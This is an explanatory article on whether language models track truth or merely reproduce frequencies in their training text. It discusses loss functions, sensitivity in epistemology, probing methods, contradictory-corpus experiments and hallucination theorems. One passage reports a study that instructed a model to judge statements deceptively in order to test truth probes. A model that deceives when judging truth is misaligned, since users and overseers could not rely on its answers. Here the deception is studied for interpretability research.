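# Do language models track truth or only agree with their training text?

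## What separates agreeing with a corpus from tracking truth?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. During pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, its corpus, most of which people wrote for other people to read. During post-training, developers then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

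A large training corpus mixes true claims with false ones, and its sources range from reference works to rumour. Models still answer many questions correctly, and there are two possible explanations. A model may repeat what most of the text says, which happens to be true on most subjects. Or it may have learned something about which claims are true, or which sources are reliable, that would lead it to the right answer even where most of the text is wrong. The difference matters most when users can't check the answer themselves.

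### What next-word prediction rewards

Next-word prediction is still the standard pretraining objective, as *RLP* (2025) notes. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the usual formula for the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each word in the corpus, given the words before it. Training lowers this loss, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence is true.

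Suppose that 70% of the passages about broken mirrors in a corpus go on to promise seven years of bad luck, and 30% say that nothing happens. If the model gives the bad-luck continuation probability q, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7. A model that put 90% on the correct continuation (q = 0.1) would have a loss of 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequency in the text, even though the more frequent continuation is false.

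GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the bad-luck answer. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) list it beside the claim that humans use 10% of their brains, and contrast such answers with GPT-3's mistakes in arithmetic. Arithmetic mistakes are failures of prediction, so a larger model that predicts better should make fewer of them. But better prediction alone should leave popular misconceptions in place, because a model that repeats them is predicting its training text correctly. They call this argument speculative, and it concerns only pretraining. Post-training methods have since reduced common misconceptions.

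The 70% in the mirror example is also an average over writers. A model predicts from the words already on the page, so it continues a physics textbook differently from a book of folklore. The objective therefore rewards a good estimate of what this kind of writer would put next. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, likewise distinguish whether someone would say X from whether X is true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes the objective as having no prior toward truth, so it takes experiments on contradictory corpora to find out whether a preference for truth arises anyway.

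A language model can give false answers without imitating false text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model fitted to an error-free corpus will, under broad conditions, still produce errors. Their clearest example is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An invented birthday agrees with nothing in the corpus, so a wrong answer is evidence of agreement with the text only when the text favours that answer.

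### The two definitions

*Corpus agreement* means basing confidence in a claim on how often the claim appears in the training text and how well it fits with the rest of that text. *Truth-tracking* means holding a claim because it is true, so that the model's answer would change if the facts were different.

The second definition comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1988) argues that a true belief must meet two conditions to count as knowledge. The first, which philosophers now call sensitivity, is that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. The second is that the person would believe the claim if it were true, even if circumstances were slightly different. A belief that meets both "tracks the truth". Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, find earlier versions of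 sensitivity in work by Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976).

Nozick discusses a case from Gilbert Harman in which a dictator dies and the first editions of the newspapers report it. Later every newspaper falsely denies the story, and everyone who reads the denial believes it or suspends judgement. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. If the dictator had lived, that person would not have believed he was dead. Nozick still says this is not knowledge, because the person kept the belief only by happening to miss the denials. A model whose corpus included the first editions but not the denials would be in the same position. Its answer would be right, but a slightly different selection of text would have made it wrong.

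Sensitivity has a well-known problem as a condition for knowledge. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example. A person can know that they have hands, and know that having hands rules out being a handless brain in a vat. Yet their belief that they are not such a brain is not sensitive, because a brain in a vat would believe the same thing. This problem matters less for measurement, because an experimenter can test whether answers depend on facts without a full theory of knowledge, and can leave such scenarios out of the test set.

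Applying the test to a model takes some care, because a model trained on text meets facts only through what people wrote about them. If water boiled at 90 °C at sea level, people would have measured that and written it down, and the model would have learned 90. In such a case agreement with the corpus is itself sensitive to the fact, at second hand. The mirror superstition is different, since people would repeat it whatever mirrors did. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes the condition explicit: training passes on a link to the facts only where the writers had corrected their claims against the facts, and where the effect of those corrections survives in the model. A corpus of dense propaganda leaves equally durable traces, but the pressures that shaped it were party discipline and audience response. Reynolds also points out that the link is historical. Once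 training ends, a new fact cannot change the model's answer unless something like a search tool brings it in. (He uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for patterned support that makes success likely in nearby cases.)

A model that repeats the majority and a model that follows the evidence give the same answer about the boiling point, so no number of such questions can distinguish them. A test can do so only if it includes questions on which most of the text is wrong.

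### Three sources and one question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the outset. Two independent sources, each right 60% of the time, give A as the answer. A third source, right 90% of the time, gives B. Assume each source is as reliable when A is true as when B is true.

Counting reports gives A two votes out of three, or 67%. Weighting by reliability means asking how probable this set of reports would be under each answer:

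- If A is true, both weaker sources are right and the strong one is wrong: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036.
- If B is true, both weaker sources are wrong and the strong one is right: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144.

The probability of A is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 20%. If the second source copied the first, its report adds no evidence, so we leave it out of the product. The two figures become 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability of A falls to 0.06 / 0.42 = 14%.

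| Rule | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Count the reports | 2 : 1 | 67% |
| Weight by reliability | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Weight by reliability, second report copied | 1 : 6 | 14% |

Six independent sources of the weaker kind would be needed to outweigh the strong one. Copies of a single weaker source could not outweigh it, however many there were, but each copy still adds a vote to the count, and text on the web is often copied.

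Few questions on an ordinary test separate the two rules, so a model with a respectable overall score could be following either. Suppose these three independent sources answer a long series of such questions. The majority is right 79% of the time, and weighting by reliability, which here amounts to following the strong source, is right 90% of the time. The two rules pick the same answer on 82% of the questions. On the other 18%, the weaker sources agree with each other against the strong one, and weighting is right four times in five while the majority is right one time in five.

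Even the better rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, because A is true one time in five given the reports above, and a model that answered B would then be wrong despite having good reasons for its answer. This kind of tracking is a matter of degree, measured by how often the answer would have changed if the fact had been different. The example also states how reliable the sources are, but a model in training isn't given these figures and would have to infer them, for instance from how often sources agree with one another.

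### Tools for looking inside a model

The evidence includes a model's *activations* as well as its outputs. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, with one list for each position in the text. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to some property of the text.

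A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements with known labels, records the activations, and fits weights so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights define what people call a truth direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, recommends fitting the same kind of probe to random labels as a control and checking how much better it does on the real ones. If it does well on both, its success may come from the probe's own flexibility.

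Researchers often score probes by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1, then the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

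With the remaining tools, researchers change something and observe the effect. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. *Steering* adds a chosen direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations while the model is producing its answer. *Finetuning* continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers learned in training, so the change lasts.

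### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can find a property in a model's activations that plays no part in the model's answers. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or later layers may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a model had output the wrong value from roughly fifty candidates. A probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. A probe can also miss information that does affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in vision models that count objects. A probe could read the count from some late activations, but patching them changed nothing. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer, although probes found little in them.

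Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, which they instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They broke the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common. Deleting features that appeared on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that appeared only on the probe's list changed 6% of answers, and deleting random features changed 1%.

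The changed answers were no more accurate than the originals. In one run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True", so the shared features acted more like a bias towards "True" than a store of facts. This result comes from one model on one task, and the probe's direction as a whole did influence behaviour. How much a readable direction influences behaviour also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were readable in all four models it examined, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only weak control over predictions.

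A probe result is best treated as a reason to run an intervention, but interventions also need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a property without effect does not prove that the model did not use it, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. They also warn that steering along one direction can disturb several features at once.

### What there is to measure

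The first quantity is *preference for true answers*, which is how much probability a model gives the true answer when its training text also supplied a false one. The model has to beat the frequency-matching baseline, the score of a model that only reproduces how often each answer occurs in training. In the three-source example, that baseline gives A a probability of 67%. A model that gave A 20% would have used more information than the count, and one that gave A 14% after a copied report would also have discounted the copy.

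Preference describes only a model's outputs, and a model could represent the truth internally while it outputs the popular falsehood. Evans and colleagues similarly distinguish a truthful system, whose statements are true, from an honest one, whose statements match what it believes. A second quantity, *encoding of truth*, therefore measures whether activations separate true statements from false ones when the false ones are more popular. If most of the true statements in the test are also the common ones, a probe that detects what people often say will score nearly as well as one that detects truth.

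The third measure is *encoding of source reliability*, where reliability means the rate at which a source's claims are true. This can differ from the source's reputation. Reliability is easy to confuse with truth because nine in ten claims from a 90% reliable source are true, so a probe for one will partly detect the other. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to attribute the same claim to different sources, and attribute both true and false claims to the same source. Separating reliability from reputation requires sources that sound authoritative but are often wrong, or obscure ones that are nearly always right. A model could do well on the first two measures and show no encoding of reliability, for example if true claims were more common in its corpus and it never had to keep track of who made them.

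## Does next-word prediction favour true answers over false ones?

In the mirror example, the superstition was more common than the truth, so a model that matched its training text had to repeat it. If right and wrong answers are equally common, a model that matches the text gives each half the probability, and any extra probability on the right answer must come from something other than frequency. Konstantin Krestnikov looked for this extra probability in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The larger models showed a modest preference for the right answer when the mistakes followed no pattern, and generally none when they all followed one wrong rule.

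### The training text

The main corpora each contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. A program writes out each problem with a step-by-step solution, and SymPy, a computer algebra system, verifies it. The right and wrong solutions have the same format.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15. The program makes a *random error* by replacing one step with something plausible but wrong, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, and the replacement varies between problems. It makes a *coherent error* by applying the same wrong rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of the same type. A model that has learned this rule can predict the wrong answer to a new problem as easily as the right one.

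The original models have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters and follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Later models follow the newer design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and have up to 3.08 billion parameters.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

Krestnikov originally relied on a test that compares the probability of a problem's correct solution with that of one wrong solution and counts how often the correct one is more probable. The test is flawed because a problem has many possible random errors but only one correct solution.

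Suppose half of the solutions to a problem in the training text are right, and the other half are split equally among four wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. If a test compares the right answer with only one wrong answer, the right answer gets 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%, of their combined probability. The model seems to favour the truth by 80 to 20, although it has only reproduced the frequencies in the text. If the test records only which answer is more probable, the right answer wins every time. The apparent preference grows with the number of wrong answers, and with 18 of them the split is about 95 to 5.

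Coherent errors don't have this problem, because one rule gives one wrong answer. The old test would therefore show a large gap between random and coherent errors even if models treated truth and falsehood identically in both cases.

The corrected measure adds up all the wrong forms:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 50%, which is the frequency-matching baseline for any corpus with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. To calculate the share, a program has to list every wrong solution the generator could produce, which is feasible for these problems but rarely for ordinary prose.

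A share above 50% is evidence that a model favours the right answer, but a lower share is ambiguous, because a model that can't do the mathematics also spreads probability over wrong answers. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on text without any errors, so their share should be 100%. In one check, models with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%, but models with 3.5 million scored 64.1%.

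### Random and coherent errors

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the 86-million-parameter models gave the right solution a share of 59.0%. On the older measures, the same models ranked the right solution higher in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons and scored 77.6% on another test. The real preference is therefore 9 points above the 50% baseline, rather than the 28 or 37 points calculated from the older measures. Smaller models scored below 50%, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, possibly because they are weak at mathematics.

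Krestnikov also built a corpus in which each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or wrongly. With this corpus, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters, and at 86 million it was 59.4%, close to the first result.

The 59.0% comes from problems in the training text, so the models may partly have been recalling solutions. A further experiment used new problems and larger models, and compared only solutions of equal length, because longer text tends to have a lower probability whether or not it is correct.

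| Test | Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem solved both ways | 86 million | 59.0% | 47–49% (all sizes, equal length) |
| Each problem solved once | 86 million | 59.4% | 50.1% |
| New problems, GPT-2 design | 86 million | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| New problems, Qwen3 design | 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| New problems, Qwen3 design | 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% |

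On new problems, only the models with the Qwen3 design clearly showed the preference. A GPT-2 design of nearly the same size (413 million parameters) scored 52.3% in one run and 50.1% in another, so size alone may not be enough. Krestnikov reports that the results held for models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, although those models trained on less than half of the available text.

Against coherent errors the share stayed near 50% throughout, which seems unavoidable. If two rules are equally common and equally consistent, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change a word of the corpus, so a learner cannot work out from the text which rule is true. That changes if the false rule has to agree with something else. In one variant, Krestnikov added steps that check a result against another area of mathematics. The smallest models then put the right solution ahead in 71% of pairs,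 up from 47%, and the 86-million-parameter models did so in 61%, up from 51%. He measured this variant only with pairs, so part of the gain may be the same illusion as before.

The models also wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.6% for those trained on coherent errors. They chose the most probable continuation at each point, which favours the right answer when wrong answers take many different forms. A system that gives its most likely answer can therefore do better when errors vary, even if it has no preference for truth. It does not have this advantage with popular misconceptions, such as those in the TruthfulQA benchmark, because people repeat them in much the same form.

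### When the model can predict the mistake

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A system that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because a word it gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. A few short rules generate all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. However, a false rule is as short as a true one. On this account, training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description, so truth benefits only when the errors have no pattern.

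One experiment varied how easily a model could predict the errors. For a problem with the right answer a × b, the wrong answer was a × b plus an offset from a fixed table of ten numbers, and a digit of the problem determined the offset. A model that learns this rule can predict the wrong answer exactly. At 474 million parameters, the share of the right answer was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% for random errors. When the offset depended on two or three digits, the models learned the rule less well, and the share rose to about 50%.

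The right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the corpus used, so the 43.4% does not show a preference for the false answer. The rest of the loss went to other wrong answers on the list, which suggests that the models were less sure of the right one. The right answer did lose its advantage once the mistakes became easy to predict. But the two corpora also contained different problems, and the models may not have been equally good at both, so Krestnikov reports the drop and leaves its cause open.

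### When errors outnumber correct solutions

When the errors were coherent, models favoured the more common answer. In a corpus where 40% of solutions were correct and 60% used the false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters ranked the false answer higher in 72% of pairs. With 20% correct and 80% false, they did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is sound here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

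Random errors had to outnumber correct solutions by more to have the same effect. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on problems with one correct solution and either two or four random errors, which gives baselines of one third and one fifth.

| Wrong solutions per problem | Baseline | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

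The right answer kept more than its frequency would give it, and the excess grew as errors became more common. Even so, with four errors per problem the models put almost two thirds of the probability on wrong answers. The preference for truth in these models adjusts the frequencies and doesn't override them. (The first row is slightly lower than 59.0% because it covers a wider set of problems.)

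### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the work, from March 2026, made much stronger claims. Its most striking result was that models favoured the right answer much more often when the errors followed two false rules instead of one. The smallest models did so in 47% of pairs with one rule, 78% with two rules, chosen at random for each problem, and 88% with ten. Krestnikov took this as support for the compression account, because a model also has to record which rule applies to each problem, which makes the false system longer to describe.

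The corrected share showed no jump, at 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The earlier jump appeared because a second rule split the wrong answers' half of the probability in two, which left the right answer more probable than either part. Krestnikov withdrew the claim. The sweep by itself is still weak evidence against the compression account, because it used models with 3.5 million parameters, which show no clear preference for right answers even when the errors are random.

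Krestnikov later tested the compression account on larger models by making the false system longer to describe in four steps, starting from a single rule. If models favour the shorter system, the share of the right answer should rise at each step. At 86 million parameters it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The share was highest for the single rule, where the account predicts it should be lowest. For that rule it was above 50% at all four model sizes, from 55.6% to 63.0%, so models can favour the truth over a consistent falsehood, an exception to the general result for coherent errors. Krestnikov now offers compression as one interpretation of the contrast between random and coherent errors, no longer as something the experiments measured.

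The evidence from ordinary prose also weakened. The March version described models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with some of the names replaced. When the replacements were random, models ranked the original paragraph above the altered one in about 70% of pairs. When they were consistent, so that every "France" became "Japan", the figure was 46% to 49%. But a name has so many possible random replacements that a frequency-matching model would score close to 100% on the random version. Krestnikov tried to calculate the corrected share for paragraphs with a single name, which had 2,764 possible false versions on average. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have scored near 100% on this test but scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, so the test could not show a preference either way. The result for consistent replacements still stands, because there is only one false version.

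The remaining preference for true answers is 5 to 9 points over random errors, in small models, on formal mathematics. All of this evidence comes from one author, who has published the code and the data generators. Ordinary text also contains clues that these corpora exclude by design, such as a formal style or the tendency of true statements to appear alongside other true statements. The results therefore can't establish how a large model treats contradictions on the web, but they do show that a model can seem to prefer the truth merely because errors are inconsistent with one another.

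### Facts that appear only once

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from rules, but not a person's birthday. The lower limit on errors about birthdays comes from a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

Their theorem concerns *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that probability in the source of its training text. This kind of calibration is a form of corpus agreement, and pretraining pushes models towards it.

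The theorem also makes simplifying assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, each with at most one fact and no errors.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- The training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely.
- The model writes without a prompt.

With n training documents, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

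rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The *monofact rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n. Miscalibration measures, from 0 to 1, how far the model is from being calibrated. For many kinds of fact, the third term is tiny because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. If the monofact rate for one of these kinds is 20%, miscalibration is 5% and there are a million documents, at least 14% of the model's statements about that kind of fact will be false.

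The argument relies on the Good–Turing estimate, an old result in statistics. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear only once, about 20% of further draws from the same source will be facts that the sample lacks. A calibrated model therefore has to assign roughly that much probability to statements absent from its training text. Nearly all such statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

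In general the bound can't be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that is almost perfectly calibrated and whose rate of false statements never exceeds the monofact rate.

The theorem excludes facts that a model can derive, such as which of two numbers is larger, so it doesn't apply to Krestnikov's problems. It also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times. Titles of books and articles usually do, since libraries, authors and other articles list them. A model may invent references for another reason, such as lacking the capacity to store every title. The later work by Kalai and colleagues recovers the theorem as a special case and extends it to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know".

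A model can escape the bound by becoming less calibrated, for example by repeating only statements from its training text. Post-training may work partly in this way. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning than before. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. Under the same assumptions about facts, they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also state falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

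They also point out that the theorem defines truth only by the source. A "fact" is any statement the source contains, and a hallucination is any statement it lacks. If the source includes the superstition about mirrors, a model that repeats it has not hallucinated. The theorem sets a minimum rate at which a model invents things, but it doesn't cover how often the model repeats other people's mistakes.

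Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts such as the actor, director and year, and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate of false statements stayed below the monofact rate because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, also rose.

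Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. In experiments that included finetuned language models, this reduced false statements by up to 40% without making the models less accurate. The repetition made the models more confident in statements they had already seen, and so less likely to invent new ones. The researchers had chosen only true statements for training, but repeating false ones would presumably make a model more confident in them too.

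## Why would a model trained only on text encode truth at all?

In Krestnikov's main corpora for *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, models could not use the correctness of one solution to judge another. In ordinary documents they may be able to, because a page that gets one fact wrong may be more likely to get others wrong. A model that detects the first error could then predict the rest of the page better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose this as a reason models come to represent truth. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

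Probes can use a large model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. This separation must come from training, because it is absent beforehand. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fitted four kinds of simple probe to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using statements about animals. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance, with random weights. The probes therefore can't be creating the separation on their own, but the model could have learned from its corpus which statements sound familiar rather than which are true.

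### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) made an earlier proposal in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Writers fall into groups with shared habits, and some groups are more accurate than others. Encyclopedia writers, for instance, share a formal style and are usually right. A model that learns to recognise such a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a persona, can continue a text as that group would, even on subjects where it has seen little of the group's writing.

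One experiment tested the idea with invented arithmetic operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, some simulated writers always used the true meanings and others always used the false ones. In a control corpus, a writer's truthfulness on one operator did not predict their truthfulness on the others. Models trained on the first corpus could extend a writer's truthfulness to new operators, but models trained on the control corpus could not do so reliably.

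As Ravfogel and colleagues describe the persona account, true and false statements also differ in vocabulary, so a model could recognise a persona from its style. In their own setup, the only clue to whether a text's second statement is true is whether its first is, and to use that clue the model must compare the first statement with what it has already learned. They also calculate how much a model gains from this comparison and show how a small network can carry it out.

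### Do false statements cluster in real documents?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in real text, using a dataset that labels whether the events in a document happened. They kept 71,274 mentions of events, from 2,913 documents, that the dataset marks as certainly true or certainly false. Of these, 2.09% were false. If false events were scattered independently, both events would be false in 0.044% of pairs from the same document. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

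The labels, however, record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is true. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who built the dataset in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. "Certainly false" means that the text says the event did not happen. In "The reinforcements never arrived", the arrival is a certainly false event, but the sentence may be true. The documents are Wikipedia articles, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) state in *MAVEN*, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. An accurate article about a cancelled expedition may contain several certainly false events. Testing the hypothesis would take a corpus of fact-checked claims grouped by document.

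The clustering is also slight. If one event in a document is certainly false, the chance that another is also false rises from about 2% to about 4%. Knowing whether one event is false would save roughly 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another is, out of a possible 0.15. These savings could add up over the many events in a long document, but a language model may still gain far less from tracking truth in real text than in the toy model below, where two neighbouring statements are always both reliable or both unreliable.

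### What a model gains by estimating truthfulness

Each training example in the toy model has four words: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. The program that generates the corpus uses the correct attribute for both subjects with probability ρ, and otherwise picks both attributes at random. Whether an example's attributes are correct or random is a latent variable, not labeled in the training data.

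Suppose ρ is 90% and the model has memorised all the correct attributes. When it reaches the last word, it can either ignore the first pair or use it to infer the status of the example:

- If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction gives the correct attribute 90% and spreads 10% over all the attributes. It loses 0.15 bits on each true example. On each random example it loses 3.32 bits more than it would by guessing evenly.
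- If it infers the status, it predicts the correct attribute with certainty in true examples and guesses evenly in random ones. Both of these extra losses disappear.

The average saving is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits per example. In general it is the binary entropy of ρ:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest at ρ = 50%, at 1 bit, and falls to 0.08 bits at 99%. The formula assumes a very large number of attributes, because with only a few, a random choice would often be correct.

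A model has to memorise facts before it can use them to judge whether a text is true. Until it has memorised the capital of France, for instance, it can't tell whether the example "France Paris" is true.

### How stored facts become a truth signal

The simplest version of the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. This layer transforms each word so far, averages the results and adds the average to the activations for the current word. Each word has an input code, which identifies it when the model reads it, and an output code, which makes it more probable as the next word. The codes are vectors at right angles to one another.

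After training, a subject contributes the output code of its attribute and subtracts its own input code. An attribute does the reverse:

- "France" contributes out(Paris) − in(France).
- "Paris" contributes in(France) − out(Paris).
- "Rome" contributes in(Italy) − out(Rome).

The contributions of "France" and "Paris" cancel when their strengths are equal. After "France Rome", four terms remain and make the activation vector longer.

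The next step is normalisation, which divides the vector by its length. Suppose the next subject is "Japan", which contributes out(Tokyo), and suppose each remaining term has length 1. The vector also contains a fixed code for the third position in the sequence. (The example leaves out smaller adjustments that the model learns for each position.) For a model with 20 facts, the results are:

| Text so far | Terms in the vector | Length | out(Tokyo) after normalisation | Probability of "Tokyo" |
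|---|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris Japan | 2 | √2 | 0.71 | 94% |
| France Rome Japan | 6 | √6 | 0.41 | 35% |

Before normalisation, out(Tokyo) is equally strong in both cases. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so dividing by its length leaves out(Tokyo) stronger and the model more confident. After the false pair, out(Paris) also remains in the vector, so "Paris" is as probable as "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in general, a network with this structure makes the correct attribute more probable than any alternative after a true pair, but only tied for most probable after a false one.

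They also prove that normalisation makes truth readable by a linear probe. Consider the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" and the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Before normalisation, the activation for each pair is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the attribute. The two true vectors therefore have the same total as the two false ones, so no weighted sum of a vector's entries can be higher for both true pairs than for both false ones. Dividing each vector by its own length breaks this equality, and the code for the position then works as a truth direction. In this example, normalisation reduces the code's strength from 1 to 0.71 after a true pair and to 0.41 after a false one.

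### Two phases of learning

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a less restricted version, which also learned the codes for its words and how much attention to pay to each one. The training data covered 512 subjects, and 99% of the examples were true. Within about 1,000 batches of training examples, the model had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute almost all the probability, even after a false pair. A linear probe could not yet tell true examples from false ones. It abruptly became able to do so at around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair, which reduced its loss.

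The second phase came later when false examples were rarer, but it still came when only one example in a thousand was false and the saving was about 0.01 bits. It never came when every example was true. The simplest version, with fixed equal attention, did develop a truth direction from true examples alone, but a model that can choose where to attend learns to ignore the first pair in that case because the pair doesn't help predict the last word.

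The same order appeared in small transformers with two, five and nine layers, trained on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people were born and which languages they speak. Ravfogel and colleagues built the clustering into this corpus by joining sentences with the same truth value, so the experiment shows that clustering in ordinary sentences is enough to produce a truth signal. Because they trained on one type of fact at a time, it doesn't show whether a signal learned from birthplaces would also work for languages.

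### Tests on pretrained models

If a pretrained model estimates how truthful a text is, it should give a true continuation a lower probability after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with facts about the languages people speak. The correct language was about 4.6 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. They then steered the model by adding the difference between its average activations for true and false statements. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, so this difference has some influence on the model's answers.

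The hypothesis predicts this drop in probability, but the drop could also occur because the model is continuing a pattern of mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in a task that needs no knowledge of the world. Models kept a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, and the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier answers. Accuracy at the hundredth step fell as the number of errors in the record rose, including in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

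Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to simply continue the text, or that the models worked out each answer from scratch because the context left out their earlier reasoning. Under either explanation, a model can respond to false context without having learned from its training text that false statements tend to appear together.

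The two phases are less distinct in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, saved at different points in its training. Each test had four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The researchers used a probe to classify this context as true or false. The entropy gap measures how much more spread out the model's prediction was after false context than after true context.

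| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
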